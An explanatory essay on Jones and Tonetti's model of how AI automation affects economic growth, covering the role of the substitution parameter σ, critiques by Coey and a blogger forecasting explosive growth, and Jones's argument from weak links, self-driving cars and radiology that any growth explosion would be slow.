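The revisions between January and March suggest that σ matters little for the next few decades. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 changed the long-run result from explosive to steady growth, but reduced the income gain in 2060 only from 19% to 13%. Using the computer industry's pace instead of that of private business raised the gain in 2040 from 3% to about 140%. The effect of σ is small partly because Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the same history for each value, which forces early growth to be similar. So critics have focused on whether that history is the right guide.

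Coey, responding to the January version, accepts the paper as an account of past automation but sees little in the model that is specific to AI. He points out that, in the model, ideas improve machines at the same rate for every task. In practice, inventors would concentrate on the tasks that limit output, because those would be the most profitable to improve. The hardest tasks might then be automated much sooner than the fitted curve implies.

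He also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so AI that improves AI cannot advance faster than general technology, as it can in Davidson and colleagues' model of research sectors. And AI might change the idea production function itself, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a small change of this kind would be enough to raise Φ for private business above one. Φ is inversely proportional to the exponent that measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so lowering that exponent from 3 to 2.8 would raise Φ from 0.95 to just above one. Lowering it to 2 would raise Φ to 1.4.

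Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which investors can accumulate and which can do the same tasks as people. This would relieve the shortage of human labor that slows growth in the model. But the model's machines are already perfect substitutes for people within each task, so digital workers would change the results only if they could do tasks that those machines do badly. Whether they could depends on how quickly AI will take over the hard tasks rather than on how tasks combine.

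The Bayesian Investor blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster simulation, and thinks Jones's model would produce similar growth to his own forecast under the blogger's assumptions. In his view, σ stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. He expects robots to do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, because AI can now learn across many tasks and mostly needs more computing power and data to control robots. He thinks growth would not depend on the tasks that might remain unautomated, such as professional sports, and that energy and other physical inputs would become the new weak links.

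For this prediction to hold, machines would have to take over roughly half of the remaining tasks every year, cutting people's share from about 18% today to 1% by the end of 2030. The measured historical rate is just under 2% a year. The blogger's main evidence is METR's data on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, which he extends to physical work. Those data are good evidence that automation of software and other computer work has accelerated, but they do not measure robots. He is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not have shown such an acceleration.

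Early automation would not be enough for 30% annual growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that people save 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output. The capital stock would then grow by only 3% a year, even if machines performed every task. Reaching 30% would also require machines several times as productive as today's, or much more saving.

### Jones's case for a slow explosion

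Jones agrees that AI may eventually transform the economy, and his slides conclude that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" He and Tonetti present their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to be a mix of the two. They argue that the start would be slow because even in the fast simulation, where the whole economy improves like computers, automating the remaining weak links takes decades.

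He also points to the long record of 2% growth in the United States. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet each transformed part of the economy, and some also automated research tasks, yet none changed the long-run growth rate. Perhaps such inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. This record is a good reason not to expect an acceleration merely because a technology is important. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could do every task people do, since none of the earlier ones could.

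Jones uses self-driving cars to illustrate the delay between showing that a machine can do something and using it everywhere. More than 20 years have passed since driverless vehicles completed a desert race organized by the US military's research agency in 2005. He uses radiology to illustrate the difference between a task and a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they are paid more. Radiologists also do work that complements reading scans, and automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

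These examples show that weak links have mattered, but they come from a period when each machine could do only a few tasks. Critics argue that a system that learned new work quickly could shorten the delay. How much it would do so is an empirical question that the choice of σ cannot settle.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one link can do great harm. For instance, someone might use an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system. This asymmetry comes from complementarity and does not depend on how fast automation proceeds. Suppose a task accounts for 1% of costs and nothing else can adjust. Under CES with σ = 0.3, unlimited output of the task would raise total output by only 0.4%, but losing 90% of the task's output would lower total output by 39%. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same loss would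 lower it by 2%.
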